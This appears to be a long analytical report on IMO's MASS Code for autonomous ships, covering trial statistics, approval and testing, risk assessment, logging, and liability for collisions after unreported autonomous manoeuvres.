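The figures may cover different parts of the voyage or different functions. Over 40 hours, 97.4 per cent would leave about an hour without the software in control, and 99 per cent would leave 24 minutes. Neither figure shows why the crew stepped in. A few seconds spent preventing a collision would matter far more than an hour of steering out of habit near a harbour, but would barely change the percentage.

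The Nippon Foundation's *Japan Takes Essential Step in Second Stage of “MEGURI 2040” Project* (2024) called the Hokuren Maru No. 2's 1,600-kilometre round trip a success. According to India Shipping News' *‘K’ Line completes 1,600 km autonomous vessel test voyage*, the ship's operator, K Line, reported that the system ran for about 96 per cent of the time on average. That figure covers only the sea area that K Line had set as the system's operational design domain. If that area had covered 80 per cent of the voyage, for example, the software would have been running for about 77 per cent of the whole trip. The 96 per cent therefore can't be compared directly with the Suzaku's 97.4 per cent.

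A high share of autonomous time and a lack of overrides, which trial operators like to quote, don't show that a voyage was safe. The Royal Majesty's autopilot followed its programmed route for at least 94 per cent of the time between leaving port and hitting the shoal, and nobody overrode it until the last five minutes.

The number of interventions is more informative but also ambiguous. A crew may rarely intervene because the software is good, or because nobody has noticed its mistakes. A cautious captain may take over from software that was about to make the right turn. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what the software was about to do at each takeover, and what would probably have happened if the crew had not intervened.

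Riviera reports that the Suzaku made 107 avoidance manoeuvres on the outward leg alone, which is more than five an hour over a 20-hour passage. The earlier estimate of an operator's workload assumed three an hour. If four ships each manoeuvred as often as the Suzaku and sent a message at the start and end of each manoeuvre, the operator would get about 43 messages an hour instead of the estimated 24. This strengthens the case for status displays and summaries on busy coasts, though ships would manoeuvre much less often in open water.

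### How much sailing would be enough?

Riviera calls the Suzaku's voyage "incident-free", which is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability. As a rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. For 107 manoeuvres, that limit is about 2.8 per cent, which would mean a failure about every seven hours at the Suzaku's rate of manoeuvring.

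To show that fewer than one manoeuvre in 100,000 ends in an accident, a ship would have to complete about 300,000 manoeuvres without an accident. The Suzaku would need more than six years of continuous sailing, and four such ships together would need about a year and seven months. The manoeuvres would also have to be reasonably varied, since thousands of easy turns on one familiar route are little evidence of how a ship would handle a difficult turn elsewhere.

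Even then, the result would apply to the software and the crew together. The people aboard are there to prevent accidents, so a clean record can't show how often the software would have had one without them. Removing the crew to find out would be reckless. It would be safer to record every takeover and near miss and simulate how each would have ended without human help, although the answer would depend on how realistic the simulation was.

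Publicity distorts the record further. The Suzaku's results came from companies with a system to promote. The Navy's collision became public because someone gave Reuters the videos, and reporters are unlikely to hear about every minor failure in a military or commercial test.

Events with no consequences are the hardest to count. If a ship's radar misses a small boat and the ship passes it safely by luck, the log shows nothing unusual, and the boat's crew may be the only people who know. An owner could find some of these cases by comparing the ship's tracks with shore radar or recorded camera images, even on voyages where nothing seemed to go wrong.

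Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) intends to analyse data from the four MEGURI2040 ships as it prepares for full commercial use by around 2030. Its first field study, however, looks at how autonomous navigation changes the crew's workload. *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026), MLIT's notice of an expert meeting on 5 August 2026, lists an interim report on the study. The findings should help owners decide how many people a ship needs, but a drop in workload could mean either that the software is handling the traffic well or that the crew has stopped checking it.

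## How unsupervised functions are approved before service

When a crewless ship makes an avoidance turn that nobody approves at the time, it relies on approval given in advance, perhaps years earlier. Under the MASS Code, a ship needs a safety certificate from its flag state or an organisation acting for that state, often a classification society. The certificate can last up to five years, with a survey each year. It covers the ship's autonomous functions within stated limits, so an operator doesn't have to give thousands of separate permissions. The people who issue it can't foresee each turn, so they have to judge the software, its limits and the arrangements for supervising it.

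IMO wants a crewless ship to be as safe as a conventional one, but does not specify an accident rate that would show this. The company seeking approval agrees the detailed criteria with the flag state. Setting them is difficult because few owners can know how often a human crew fails at a particular task, such as anchoring in time after an engine failure.

### From a first design to a certificate

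The approval process has five steps, which may overlap. The flag state may also accept a different process.

| Step | Main documents | What they settle about an autonomous function |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design development | Concept of operations, high-level risk assessment | What the function is for and whether it is critical to safety |
| Preliminary design approval | Full risk assessment, task allocation summary, regulatory gap analysis, test plan | Who does what, what could go wrong and how tests will check it |
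| Testing | Test and simulation reports | Whether the function works as described |
| Final approval | Final design documents, argument that the ship is as safe as a conventional one | Under what conditions the ship may use it |
| Operation | Revised documents, if anything changes | Whether the approval still holds |

Every step of approval is based on the concept of operations. The task allocation summary divides the work between people and software in normal, abnormal and emergency situations. IMO wants this summary to be detailed enough for the flag state to evaluate the operators' workload. An owner who plans to have one person supervise four ships should therefore have to explain how that person would notice a mistake on one ship while looking at another.

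The results go into the MASS Record, which stays attached to the certificate. The record lists the ship's modes of operation by function for each phase of the voyage, including who or what supervises each function. Neither the record nor the Code's description of those modes has an entry for messages to the operator. But the flag state may attach conditions to the ship's operation, and could require a message whenever the ship begins an emergency manoeuvre.

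A ship can start work before it has finished all its tests. Once its individual systems have passed their tests, the flag state may issue a provisional certificate for a set period and area. IMO wants extra protection during this time, such as operating the ship in a different mode from the final one. For example, a ship designed to sail without a crew might carry one.

According to IMO's records, one view in the May debate was that the draft didn't make clear whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates. Under the adopted text, the "Administration" issues them, which in SOLAS means the flag state. The text doesn't oblige other countries to accept the tests, and one government reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

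### Anchoring after a loss of propulsion

IMO lists several suitable risk assessment methods, including RBAT, a risk-based assessment tool for autonomous ships. The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), written by the classification society DNV GL (now DNV), describes how an RBAT analysis begins.

The analyst starts with the ship's mission, such as carrying cargo between two ports, and divides it into phases, operations and functions. Emergency response is a separate phase, which includes anchoring after a loss of propulsion. The analyst then breaks the function into control actions and records who or what performs each one, and whether anyone else supports or supervises it. The table shows this breakdown for an invented design.

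| Control action | Performed by | Other person involved |
|---|---|---|
| Detect that the propeller has stopped | Engine monitoring system | None |
| Predict the drift, and check the depth and charted cables | Navigation system | Operator supports: she loaded the cable chart before the voyage |
| Decide to anchor | Navigation system | None |
| Release the anchor | Anchor controller | Operator supervises: she can release the second anchor |
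| Check that the ship has stopped drifting | Navigation system | Operator supervises |

Nobody supervises the decision to anchor, so the ship can start this function without permission.

The European Maritime Safety Agency left the list of hazards and the risk model to a second report. The ratings in the rest of this example are invented but follow the Code's principle that a greater risk needs more independent layers of mitigation.

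Suppose the ship loses propulsion half a mile from a shoal and drifts towards it at 1 knot. It will run aground in 30 minutes. The hazard is that the anchor doesn't release or doesn't hold. Nobody is aboard, but the ship could break up and spill its fuel, so the analyst rates the severity at 4 out of 5. The flag state wants three independent layers of mitigation for that rating.

| Possible layer | Does it count? |
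|---|---|
| The software releases the first anchor | Yes |
| The operator releases the second anchor, using a separate controller, battery and radio link | Yes, if she knows in time that the ship is drifting |
| The engine restarts | No, because the fault that stopped it may also prevent a restart |
| A tug tows the ship away | No, because the nearest one is 90 minutes away |

With only two layers, the design fails. The owner could add a third by keeping the ship at least 2 miles from any shoal. The drift would then take two hours, leaving the tug half an hour to take the ship in tow. With nobody aboard to handle a towline, the ship would also need towing gear that software or an operator can deploy. IMO recommends such gear where there is no other quick way to do it. The design would then be acceptable, but only with the 2-mile limit, which would go into the MASS Record.

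The second layer depends on the ship sending the operator a message. If the ship tried to anchor without notifying anyone and the anchor jammed, the operator might not find out until the ship was aground. The analyst would therefore have to remove the operator from the list, and the design would fail even with the 2-mile limit. This means a risk assessment can make a message necessary even where no specific rule requires one.

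Each hazard needs its own analysis. The anchor might also drop at the wrong moment, for example while a technician is repairing the winch. A message to shore would do little to protect the technician. IMO wants ships to have a way to stop software and remote operators from starting machinery while authorised people are working on it, and a lock on the winch would do this.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

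Counting layers works best for accidents caused by a component failure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which every component works as its designers intended. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the method, and IMO includes it in the same list as RBAT.

The analyst draws a diagram of the people and systems that control the ship, showing the commands each one sends and the feedback it receives. For every command, the analyst considers four ways it could be dangerous:

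- the controller doesn't send it when the ship needs it;
- the controller sends it when it would cause harm;
- it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or continues too long.

The analyst then works out how each of these could happen.

Suppose a ship's power system stops the propeller for 40 seconds while it switches from one supply to another. The engine monitor correctly reports the stop. The navigation system treats it as a loss of propulsion, as its designers intended, and drops the anchor at 8 knots, which could tear out the chain. No component has failed, so a search for broken parts could easily miss the danger. An STPA diagram would show that the navigation system gets no feedback about whether a stop is deliberate. The Royal Majesty had a similar problem because its autopilot didn't check the marker its receiver used for bad data.

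The IMO calls flaws like these "systemic" and wants the risk assessment to cover them. STPA is also useful for examining notification, because its diagram shows which feedback reaches the operator, and the analyst can ask what the operator would do without it. But STPA doesn't produce a probability, so a flag state still needs another way to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

The available methods leave a lot to judgement. IACS (2026) considers the lack of clear requirements the main obstacle to autonomous ships, and is drafting a recommendation on which risk assessment techniques suit such complex systems. Some of its members have their own procedures. DNV's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* presents the company's assurance frameworks as a complement to the Code. The frameworks may well be useful, but DNV has a commercial interest in presenting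 them this way.

### How many tests are enough?

The test plan should concentrate on the functions that the risk assessment found most dangerous. IMO wants it to cover wrong or unexpected inputs, inputs that arrive out of order or at odd times, system faults and fallback states. Remote operators should take part in realistic trials before the ship gets its certificate. For a function that doesn't notify them, a useful trial would be to introduce a fault without warning and time how long they take to notice it.

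IMO's approval and testing provisions don't specify a number of tests, but statistics gives a minimum for any claim about failure rates. If anchoring fails with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, testers need enough successes to make that chance 5 per cent or less:

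(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.05

For small values of *p*, this gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, the rule of thumb applied earlier to the Suzaku's voyage. Showing that anchoring fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 consecutive successes. If one attempt fails, the total rises to about 4,700 attempts. Dropping a ship's anchor that many times for a certificate is impractical. Twenty successful drops, a more realistic number, show only that the failure rate is probably below about one in seven.

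Independent layers reduce the number of tests needed. If each of two layers fails at most once in 50 attempts, they should fail together at most once in 2,500. Testers can support this figure with about 150 successful tests of each layer, instead of 7,500 tests of the two together, though with 90 rather than 95 per cent confidence. But the calculation is valid only if the layers are independent. If a power cut disables both once in 200 attempts, they will fail together at least that often, and separate tests may never reveal the shared fault.

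Simulation can supply far more runs. Five wind strengths, five currents, four depths, three types of seabed, three loading conditions and four faults make 3,600 combinations, which a computer could work through quickly. However, 3,600 successes wouldn't prove a failure rate below one in 1,000, because real emergencies don't occur evenly across the combinations. Errors in the simulator can also affect many runs at once. If it overestimates how well an anchor grips mud, the results of all 1,200 runs on mud will be too optimistic.

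A few real drops on mud could expose that error. IMO recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale trials but doesn't accept simulation as a replacement. A sensible plan would use simulation to find the hardest cases and full-scale tests to check the simulator's results for them. Testers can also search for failures, as Sitorus and colleagues did when they trained other ships to cause collisions. This doesn't give a failure rate either, but it can reveal a weakness much sooner than thousands of ordinary runs.

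### When a software update reopens approval

Test results apply to the tested version of the software. IMO wants an additional survey after any major modification to autonomous systems. A software update may count as a major modification if it could affect the software's compatibility, security or stability. The owner should also re-evaluate the concept of operations after any software change. If the concept changes, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment, and the flag state may decide how much work this involves.

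Small updates can be hard to classify. Suppose an owner changes one setting so the ship stops reporting its avoidance turns. The software is as compatible, secure and stable as before, so the owner could argue that the update needs no survey. If the concept of operations states that the operator gets a message after each turn, the update contradicts it and the owner has to revise the risk assessment. If it doesn't mention messages, the owner may conclude that nothing has changed. A flag state that wants operators to get these messages should therefore require the concept of operations to describe them.

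Learned software is harder to update safely than software built from written rules. When a programmer changes one rule, testers can focus on the situations where it applies. Retraining may change the software's behaviour in any situation, including encounters it used to handle well. The owner can rerun old simulations cheaply, but may also have to repeat some sea trials.

Approval can also end without any change to the software. The certificate lapses if the ship misses a survey or moves to another flag, and the new flag state must then confirm that the ship complies. If a remote operations centre loses its certificate, the flag state should review the ship's certificate as well.

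### Warships, workboats and trials

The MASS Code doesn't apply to warships. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's *DSA03-DMR Guide to Regulation of Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2024) covers crewless naval craft on and under the water. A registration committee classifies each system as a vessel or equipment. Vessels come under COLREG and the other maritime treaties the guide describes. People using equipment must still keep others safe, which may mean following COLREG near other ships.

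The Ministry wants more evidence of safety for craft that are more autonomous or work farther from their operators. A colour chart runs from green to red as distance grows and communication decreases. This ties the evidence required to loss of contact more directly than the IMO's approach, which relates the level of detail to complexity, novelty and risk. However, a vessel with a perfect link might still not report its turns, so the colour doesn't determine what its operator will know.

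A naval craft's risk category can change while it is in service. A craft that has worked only within sight of its operator may need a new assessment before it goes over the horizon. The Ministry of Defence may leave low-risk systems off its shipping register where the law doesn't require registration.

In Britain, the third edition of the Workboat Code covers small commercial craft, including crewless vessels. Regulations made in 2023 gave it legal force. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency publishes the code, along with guidance on certifying vessels that use innovative technology. The Ministry of Defence thinks the code may be a suitable baseline for some naval craft, depending on their operational envelope. Since the MASS Code is voluntary and mainly for larger ships, a small survey boat in British waters may face stricter legal duties than a large autonomous cargo ship under the MASS Code.

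Countries can also permit trials in their own waters. *MPA, Ocean Infinity to trial autonomous and remote marine operations in Singapore port waters* (CNA, August 2026) reported plans for one between Singapore's port authority and Ocean Infinity. IMO's interim guidelines for such trials predate its adoption of the Code. IMO reports that someone proposed reviewing them after the adoption, but the working group decided that this was outside its remit and left it to interested parties to submit papers. For now, a company that tests the same vessel in two countries may have to satisfy two authorities that disagree about what an operator needs to know.

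### Will the experience-building phase count silent decisions?

IMO's safety committee has not yet designed the template that governments will use to report on the voluntary Code, so it is unclear whether their reports will include autonomous actions or human interventions.

The committee has several proposals to consider. Japan suggested a standard form with three categories of feedback. South Korea proposed three stages, modelled on an earlier exercise for ballast water. The industry alliance One Sea asked for standardised data and strict deadlines. According to IMO, delegations wanted standardised reporting that wasn't too burdensome, and some stressed that developing countries have limited capacity to take part.

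Shahbakhsh (2026), in *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)*, recommends that governments collect data including the waters, the mode of operation and the time spent in it, where the master and operators were, and whether control was individual, shared, transferred or unclear. Shahbakhsh also wants reports of near misses, unsafe states and failed transfers of control, and warns that narrow, promotional trials could create false confidence.

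This would be much better than a single percentage of autonomous time, but it leaves out how often each function started. Ten interventions could be alarming after 50 avoidance turns but reassuring after 50,000. It also leaves out whether the operator had received a message before she intervened. Without that information, governments can't compare ships that notify operators of their turns with ships that don't, and the binding Code's drafters will have little evidence on whether notification makes ships safer.

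Collecting these facts needn't be burdensome. A ship that turned as often as the Suzaku and spent half the year at sea would make about 23,000 avoidance turns a year, but the owner could report the total and give details only of interventions, near misses and failed takeovers. The ship's log should already contain most of this, but the IMO only requires it to be kept for 30 days, so an owner who waited until the end of the year might have lost much of it.

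Other crews may have to report near misses that can't be found in a ship's log. Singapore launched confidential near-miss reporting for the maritime industry at the event where it announced the Ocean Infinity trial, according to CNA. If a scheme like this accepted reports from fishing crews, it could pick up cases where a crewless ship passed dangerously close to their boats without detecting them.

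## Who is responsible for a decision nobody was told about

When a crewless ship hits a fishing boat after a turn it didn't report to anyone, investigators can't ask an officer on the bridge what happened. In its briefing *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), the law firm Hill Dickinson predicts that data and audit trails will become more important evidence than interviews with the master and crew. The firm also notes that the MASS Code doesn't allocate liability. Courts will therefore have to apply older laws, most of which assume a crew aboard, to whatever the ship recorded.

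### What a log needs

The IMO wants a ship's log to cover remote control as well as automated decisions, so that investigators can restore a complete record of the ship's operations. Owners should be able to protect data stored aboard during an accident and retrieve it afterwards. The existing rules on voyage data recorders, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply. These record voices on the bridge of a conventional ship, but the conversations about a crewless ship take place in the control centre, so investigators will want a recording from there too.

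The Code has no list of entries, but the earlier example of the missed fishing boat shows what an investigator would look for. Suppose the northbound ship's unreported turn began at 14:00. The operator, busy with three other ships, looked at the camera pictures at 14:03, about a minute too late to prevent a collision at 14:05.

| Log entry | In this case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
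| Raw sensor data | The camera images show the boat; the radar echoes don't | Could anything aboard have detected the boat? |
| Tracks | One vessel, crossing from starboard | Which vessels did the software allow for? |
| Options | It chose a 30-degree turn and rejected slowing down | Why did the ship turn? |
| Software version and settings | Version 4.2, with a 1-mile limit | Was this the system that the flag state approved? |
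| Messages and displays | No message; the status line changed to "avoiding vessel" | What could the operator have known? |
| People in charge | The master and operator, with handover times | Who was responsible at each moment? |
| Times, all from one clock | Turn at 14:00:00, camera pictures opened at 14:03:00 | Could anyone have acted in time? |

Investigators need the raw sensor data because the software's list of tracks omits the fishing boat. With only that list, they would see a ship turning toward apparently empty water. Owners may want to leave the raw data out because it takes up the most space, but eight cameras recording at 4 megabits a second each would fill about 10 terabytes in 30 days, and storing that is a small expense for a cargo ship.

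Learned software has no written rule for the log to record, but if the owner has kept the exact software version and its inputs, investigators can rerun the decision. They can then add the fishing boat to the tracks and see whether the software still chooses that turn. This would show whether the missing track caused the collision, though perhaps not why the software missed the boat. IMO wants software to be auditable, traceable to the organisations that develop, deploy or operate it, and explainable "for all decision-making processes", but it doesn't specify how good an explanation has to be.

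The owner should give the log to the flag state and accident investigators on request. The logging provision doesn't give access to the master, the operator or the fishing boat's owner. Each may need the log to make their case, and might have to ask a court for it.

The 30-day minimum for keeping the log may also be too short. A large crewless ship could run down a small boat without anyone noticing, and a missing fisherman's family might need more than a month to find out which ships had passed. Under the 1910 convention on collisions between vessels, which many countries apply, claimants generally have two years to sue. But if the cause of a collision remains in doubt, the convention leaves each side to bear its own losses. So a missing log could help the company that failed to keep it, unless the court holds the missing log against the company.

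### Why a log can't replace a notice

The log helps people only after the collision, while a message at 14:00 could have prompted the operator to look in time to prevent it.

Whether the ship sent its operator a message also affects who is to blame. If she received one, a lawyer can ask why she didn't look, but if the ship sent nothing, the lawyer has to ask who decided not to notify her.

This gives companies a good reason to send messages but also a bad one, because reporting every turn could shift the blame to operators who have no time to read the reports. A court should therefore ask whether the operator could realistically have acted on a message, not just whether she received it. The court would need a record of her workload at the time, including the other alerts she was handling.

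### The master

The Code requires every ship to have a responsible master. Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), the main treaty on states' rights and duties at sea, similarly requires the flag state to ensure that a properly qualified master and officers are in charge of each ship.

The master of a crewless ship may be able to command it from ashore. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, an analysis from UiT The Arctic University of Norway, argues that UNCLOS is concerned with whether control is qualified and effective, and doesn't make legal command depend on being on the bridge. However, the IMO wants the master aboard if anyone else is.

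When one person is responsible, everyone knows who can give the final order. If command were split between an operator, a company and a programmer, each might wait for another to act. In May 2024, a joint working group of three IMO committees agreed that masters may delegate some tasks but not their overriding responsibility and authority (IMO, *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, 2024). Two years later, according to IMO, the safety committee decided that the Code didn't yet need separate provisions on delegation.

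Command may still change hands during a voyage. Suppose the northbound ship's master hands over to a colleague at 14:02, two minutes after the unreported turn began. The old master was responsible when the ship turned, but the new one is responsible when it hits the boat at 14:05. IMO wants new masters to have enough time to understand the situation before they take over, so a handover during a manoeuvre looks like a mistake, but neither master had a reason to delay it if neither knew about the manoeuvre.

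Someone in the joint working group was also concerned that changing masters frequently on a shift rota could make the responsibility hard to fulfil. Ferry companies commonly change masters this way, but a ferry's new master is aboard and can see the ship's surroundings directly.

### The operator and the companies

Under Rule 2 of COLREG, nothing in the regulations excuses a vessel, its owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting the rules or the ordinary practice of seamen. It isn't clear that "crew" includes a remote operator. The MASS Code uses "onboard crew" for people on the ship, but it lets a flag state treat the control centre as directly associated with the bridge, so the usual watchkeeping rules may apply there.

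Blaming the operator would be reasonable if she had left her desk or ignored the boat on her screen, because she was supervising the ship and could override its software. In the example, though, she was checking four ships in the planned order, and nothing prompted her to look at this one sooner. Blaming her for that would punish her for a workload that somebody else had set.

The shipping company is easier to hold responsible. The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, requires a ship's operating company to have a safety management system. The MASS Code extends that system to remote control and calls for the company to document how it divides tasks among itself, the ship and the control centre. COLREG Rule 2 also names the owner, and employers are usually liable for their employees' negligence.

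The company also decided to have each operator oversee four ships and to send operators no messages about turns. This saved it money, and it can insure itself against the consequences. It may object that it bought approved software it could not inspect and followed the approved procedures exactly. This is a stronger argument against blaming the company than against making it pay, because it can compensate the victim first and then try to recover the money from the software maker. International rules usually let shipowners cap their total liability according to the size of the ship. An owner loses the cap by personally causing the loss, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that such a loss would probably result.

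A separate company may run the control centre. Under the Code, that company may have its own safety management system, which should supplement the shipping company's. If it draws up the rotas, trains the operators and designs their screens, it should be responsible for an overworked operator or a hidden alert. But it may have no influence over the ship's software, and a contract that pays a fixed fee per ship gives it little reason to hire more people.

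The older liability treaties weren't written with such a company in mind, so it is unclear whether the company could use the shipowner's cap on liability. Hill Dickinson suggests that the industry may start to allocate these risks in charterparties (contracts for hiring ships) and other shipping contracts. That would help the companies predict their costs, but these contracts can't take away the rights of people who didn't sign them, such as fishermen.

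### The software maker

The maker could have improved the detector before the collision, and liability would give it a reason to do so. Hill Dickinson thinks liability may extend to software developers, beyond the owners, operators and charterers whom claimants usually pursue. The traceability that IMO wants would help claimants find the right developer, but their right to compensation has to come from national law.

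This law is about to change in the European Union. The product liability directive adopted in 2024 applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defect even if they took reasonable care.

An injured fisherman could therefore claim without proving negligence, although he would still have to show that the software was defective and caused his injury. The court could order the maker to disclose evidence. If the technology's complexity made his case excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume the defect or the causal link, provided he showed it was likely. The directive excludes property used only for work, so he couldn't use it to claim for his boat, although the owner of a private sailing boat could.

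The maker's best defence is that missing one boat doesn't prove a defect. All detectors miss some objects, and neither COLREG nor the MASS Code sets an acceptable miss rate. The maker could also argue that the owner chose the route, the number of ships per operator and whether the ship reported its turns. That argument would be fairly strong if the maker had supplied a notification function and the owner had switched it off, but weaker if the software had no such function.

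### The flag state

Under article 94 of UNCLOS, a flag state must exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. The northbound ship's flag state also approved the ship's envelope and the minimum crew at its control centre, and it could have required a message after every turn. On paper, it had more power than anyone else to prevent an unreported manoeuvre.

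Its power may stop at the coast of another country, however. Halog and Margat (2025), in *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres*, examine what happens when a ship's control centre is in a third country. They note that most scholars simply assume article 94 covers the centre, and they disagree for three reasons:

- Article 94 belongs to a part of UNCLOS on the high seas. Other articles extend it to some coastal waters, but none extends it to land.
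- The article covers ships and their crews. A control centre isn't a ship, because it can't move, and the people in it aren't aboard one.
- Even if the article did apply, the flag state couldn't enforce its rules on another country's territory without running into that country's own jurisdiction.

Halog and Margat consider whether a ship and its control centre could count as a single functional unit, since neither is much use without the other. This makes practical sense but would stretch the usual meaning of "ship" far.

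Suppose the northbound ship is registered in one country and its control centre is in another. After the collision, the flag state's inspector wants to seize the centre's recordings, but probably needs permission from the other country's authorities. By the time permission arrives, the 30 days may be over. IMO's Legal Committee has recognised that the two countries would need an arrangement for effective oversight. They should make one that covers access to records before the ship sails.

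The flag state also has some leverage that doesn't require entering the control centre. Under the MASS Code, a centre needs a certificate for each ship it operates, issued by the ship's flag state or an organisation acting for it. If the centre refused to hand over its recordings, the flag state could withdraw the certificate and keep the ship from using the centre. This wouldn't recover the recordings of a past collision, but it should make other centres more cooperative.

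None of this helps the fisherman much. A flag state owes its duties under UNCLOS mainly to other states, and suing a foreign government is difficult in most courts. The most likely consequence of a poor approval is a complaint from another government, which the flag state then has to investigate.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, identifies another possible gap. UNCLOS treats pollution as something that humans introduce into the sea, so a spill caused entirely by software might not count as pollution. This argument seems unlikely to succeed, because people still load the fuel and send the ship to sea. Friedman also notes that states have a separate duty to prevent pollution from vessels.

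### The same collision inside and outside the envelope

Suppose the collision causes €500,000 of damage to the fishing boat and €100,000 to the cargo ship. The boat's skipper, who was below deck and not keeping a lookout, is injured. Under the 1910 convention, each side pays in proportion to its fault. If a court puts 80 per cent of the fault on the cargo ship and 20 per cent on the boat, the shipping company owes €400,000 and the boat's owner owes €20,000, so the company pays the difference, €380,000. The skipper's claim for his injuries is separate.

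The first possibility is that the ship was **inside its approved envelope**, with 10 miles of visibility, waves 1 metre high and every setting matching the approved documents. The company might then argue that the ship did exactly what the flag state had allowed.

The flag state's approval probably wouldn't be enough to clear the cargo ship of fault, because it doesn't change the collision regulations (COLREG), which require a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all other available means. The cameras showed the boat, and a sailor on the bridge would probably have seen it, so the court could still find the ship at fault. If no sensor had shown the boat and no competent sailor could have seen it, the court might treat the collision as an accident without fault, in which case the boat's owner would bear the whole €500,000.

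In another version of this hypothetical case, the ship was outside its envelope because the waves were 3 metres high and the approved limit was 2. It should have entered a fallback state before 14:00, but it kept going.

| Party | Inside the envelope | Outside the envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Hard to blame, since no alert arrived and the approved plan allowed unreported turns | At fault if an alert arrived and the master let the ship continue |
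| Operator | Hard to blame if she followed the planned checks | At fault if she dismissed the alert |
| Shipping company | Pays as owner | Pays as owner, and may lose its liability cap if its managers recklessly raised the wave limit |
| Control-centre company | Hard to blame if it met the approved staffing level | At fault if its screens hid the alert |
| Software maker | Has to explain why the software missed a boat that the cameras showed | Also has to explain why the software ignored the wave limit, unless someone else changed it |
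| Flag state | Open to criticism for approving four ships per operator without messages | Set a limit, but may have failed to check that the company observed it |

The shipping company probably pays in both cases. The envelope matters more for deciding who else is at fault, which depends on why the ship kept going. The log should show whether the software measured the waves correctly, whether it sent an alert and whether anyone had changed the limit.

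Breaking the limit doesn't prove that the company caused the collision. The company could argue that the waves were irrelevant because the cameras showed the boat clearly. The boat's owner could reply that the ship would not have made the turn if it had stopped when the waves reached 2 metres.

The difference would also matter to insurers, because cover for a shipowner's liabilities commonly depends on meeting the flag state's requirements. If the company had knowingly operated outside the envelope, its insurer might refuse to pay, and a small company might then be unable to pay the fisherman. If the insurer did pay, it could normally take over the company's right to claim from the software maker. Hill Dickinson expects automated decisions and interruptions in the link to affect insurers' positions on coverage, so insurers have reason to ask for detailed logs before insuring a ship. The firm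 says they may also ask for proof of satisfactory cyber defences.

### Is it fair to hold the master responsible?

The inside case is the hardest for the Code's rule on masters. The master received no alert, had no reason to suspect a turn and couldn't have stopped it in time, but was still responsible for the ship's safe operation. Friedman sees a more general contradiction in the Code, which defines autonomous functions as operating without human intervention but also requires human oversight. Friedman's article relied on a draft of the Code, but the adopted text contains both provisions.

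The traditional view is that masters have always been responsible for what other people do on their ships. A master remains in command even while asleep, when an officer is steering. By that reasoning, the master is also responsible for a turn that an autonomous system makes without reporting it.

The comparison between the software and a ship's officer is only partly convincing. A master can get to know an officer, judge how far to trust them and leave standing orders about when to call. A good officer also calls when unsure, but software that doesn't detect its mistake won't send an alert. The company may also have fixed the reporting settings before the master took command. The Code requires the master to have access to alerts and the means to intervene, but doesn't explicitly let the master decide which turns the ship should report.

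Giving masters that power would make the traditional reply much stronger. Before entering a fishing ground, a master could order the ship to report every turn, as a captain might tell an officer to call if fishing boats appeared. A master who could have done so and didn't would have less reason to complain about being held responsible.

The answer also depends on what "responsible" means. Investigators can reasonably expect a master to explain a collision, even one the master knew nothing about. The owner is usually liable for compensation. Criminal punishment is much harder to justify, because serious offences generally require some personal fault, and a master who received no warning and followed sensible procedures may not have been at fault.

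Seafarers' organisations haven't asked IMO to relieve masters of this responsibility. The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) contains a German draft that lists the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) among its co-sponsors. The draft made the master responsible at all times and allowed only one master at a time, and both rules are in the adopted Code. An earlier IMO working group had supported in principle letting one master command several ships, but the draft left that question to the experience-building phase.

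The unions have an interest in the rule that keeps a qualified master in charge, since it protects jobs and authority as well as safety. ITF (2023), reporting on research with two Korean institutes, called for transparent and reliable technology, with crews' expertise central to decisions. The researchers interviewed only 17 seafarers, so their findings can't represent the whole profession. Still, it is hard to see how a master's expertise could be central to a decision the master doesn't know about.

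Prosecution is a concern for masters of conventional ships. According to BIMCO, the shipowners' association, delegations at the IMO Legal Committee's April 2026 session discussed how long detentions and unclear legal processes affect seafarers, particularly masters (*IMO Legal Committee advances work on liability, seafarer protection*, 2026). LISCR (2026), which administers Liberia's ship registry, reports that delegations considered new rules less urgent than using the existing international guidelines on fair treatment, including by training police and prosecutors.

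A master ashore is safer from arrest because the country where the collision happened can't take the master off the ship, but that country could still seek extradition or arrest the master on a later visit. It is also unclear whether guidelines written for seafarers protect someone who works in an office.

After a collision on the high seas, UNCLOS allows the master, or anyone else in the ship's service, to be prosecuted only in the flag state or their own country. If the control centre is in a third country, prosecutors there may argue that the master's alleged neglect took place on land and falls under their own laws. Halog and Margat's doubts about applying the high-seas rules on land could support that argument. If it succeeded, the master would have less protection than a captain aboard.

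### What the Legal Committee has decided

IMO's Legal Committee has made little progress on these questions. In March 2025 it discussed jurisdiction over control centres (BIMCO, 2025). In April 2026 it adopted a revised work plan for autonomous ships but rejected a proposal to set up a working group at its next session. According to LISCR, the committee considered a working group premature until the safety committee had made further progress on the MASS Code. The safety committee adopted the Code a month later, so that reason for waiting has largely gone.

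In April, one delegation insisted that autonomous shipping must not weaken the legal link between a ship and its flag state. The joint working group had already left the Legal Committee to consider how connectivity might affect liability. If a message about a turn never arrives because a satellite service has failed, the service provider could become another party to the dispute.

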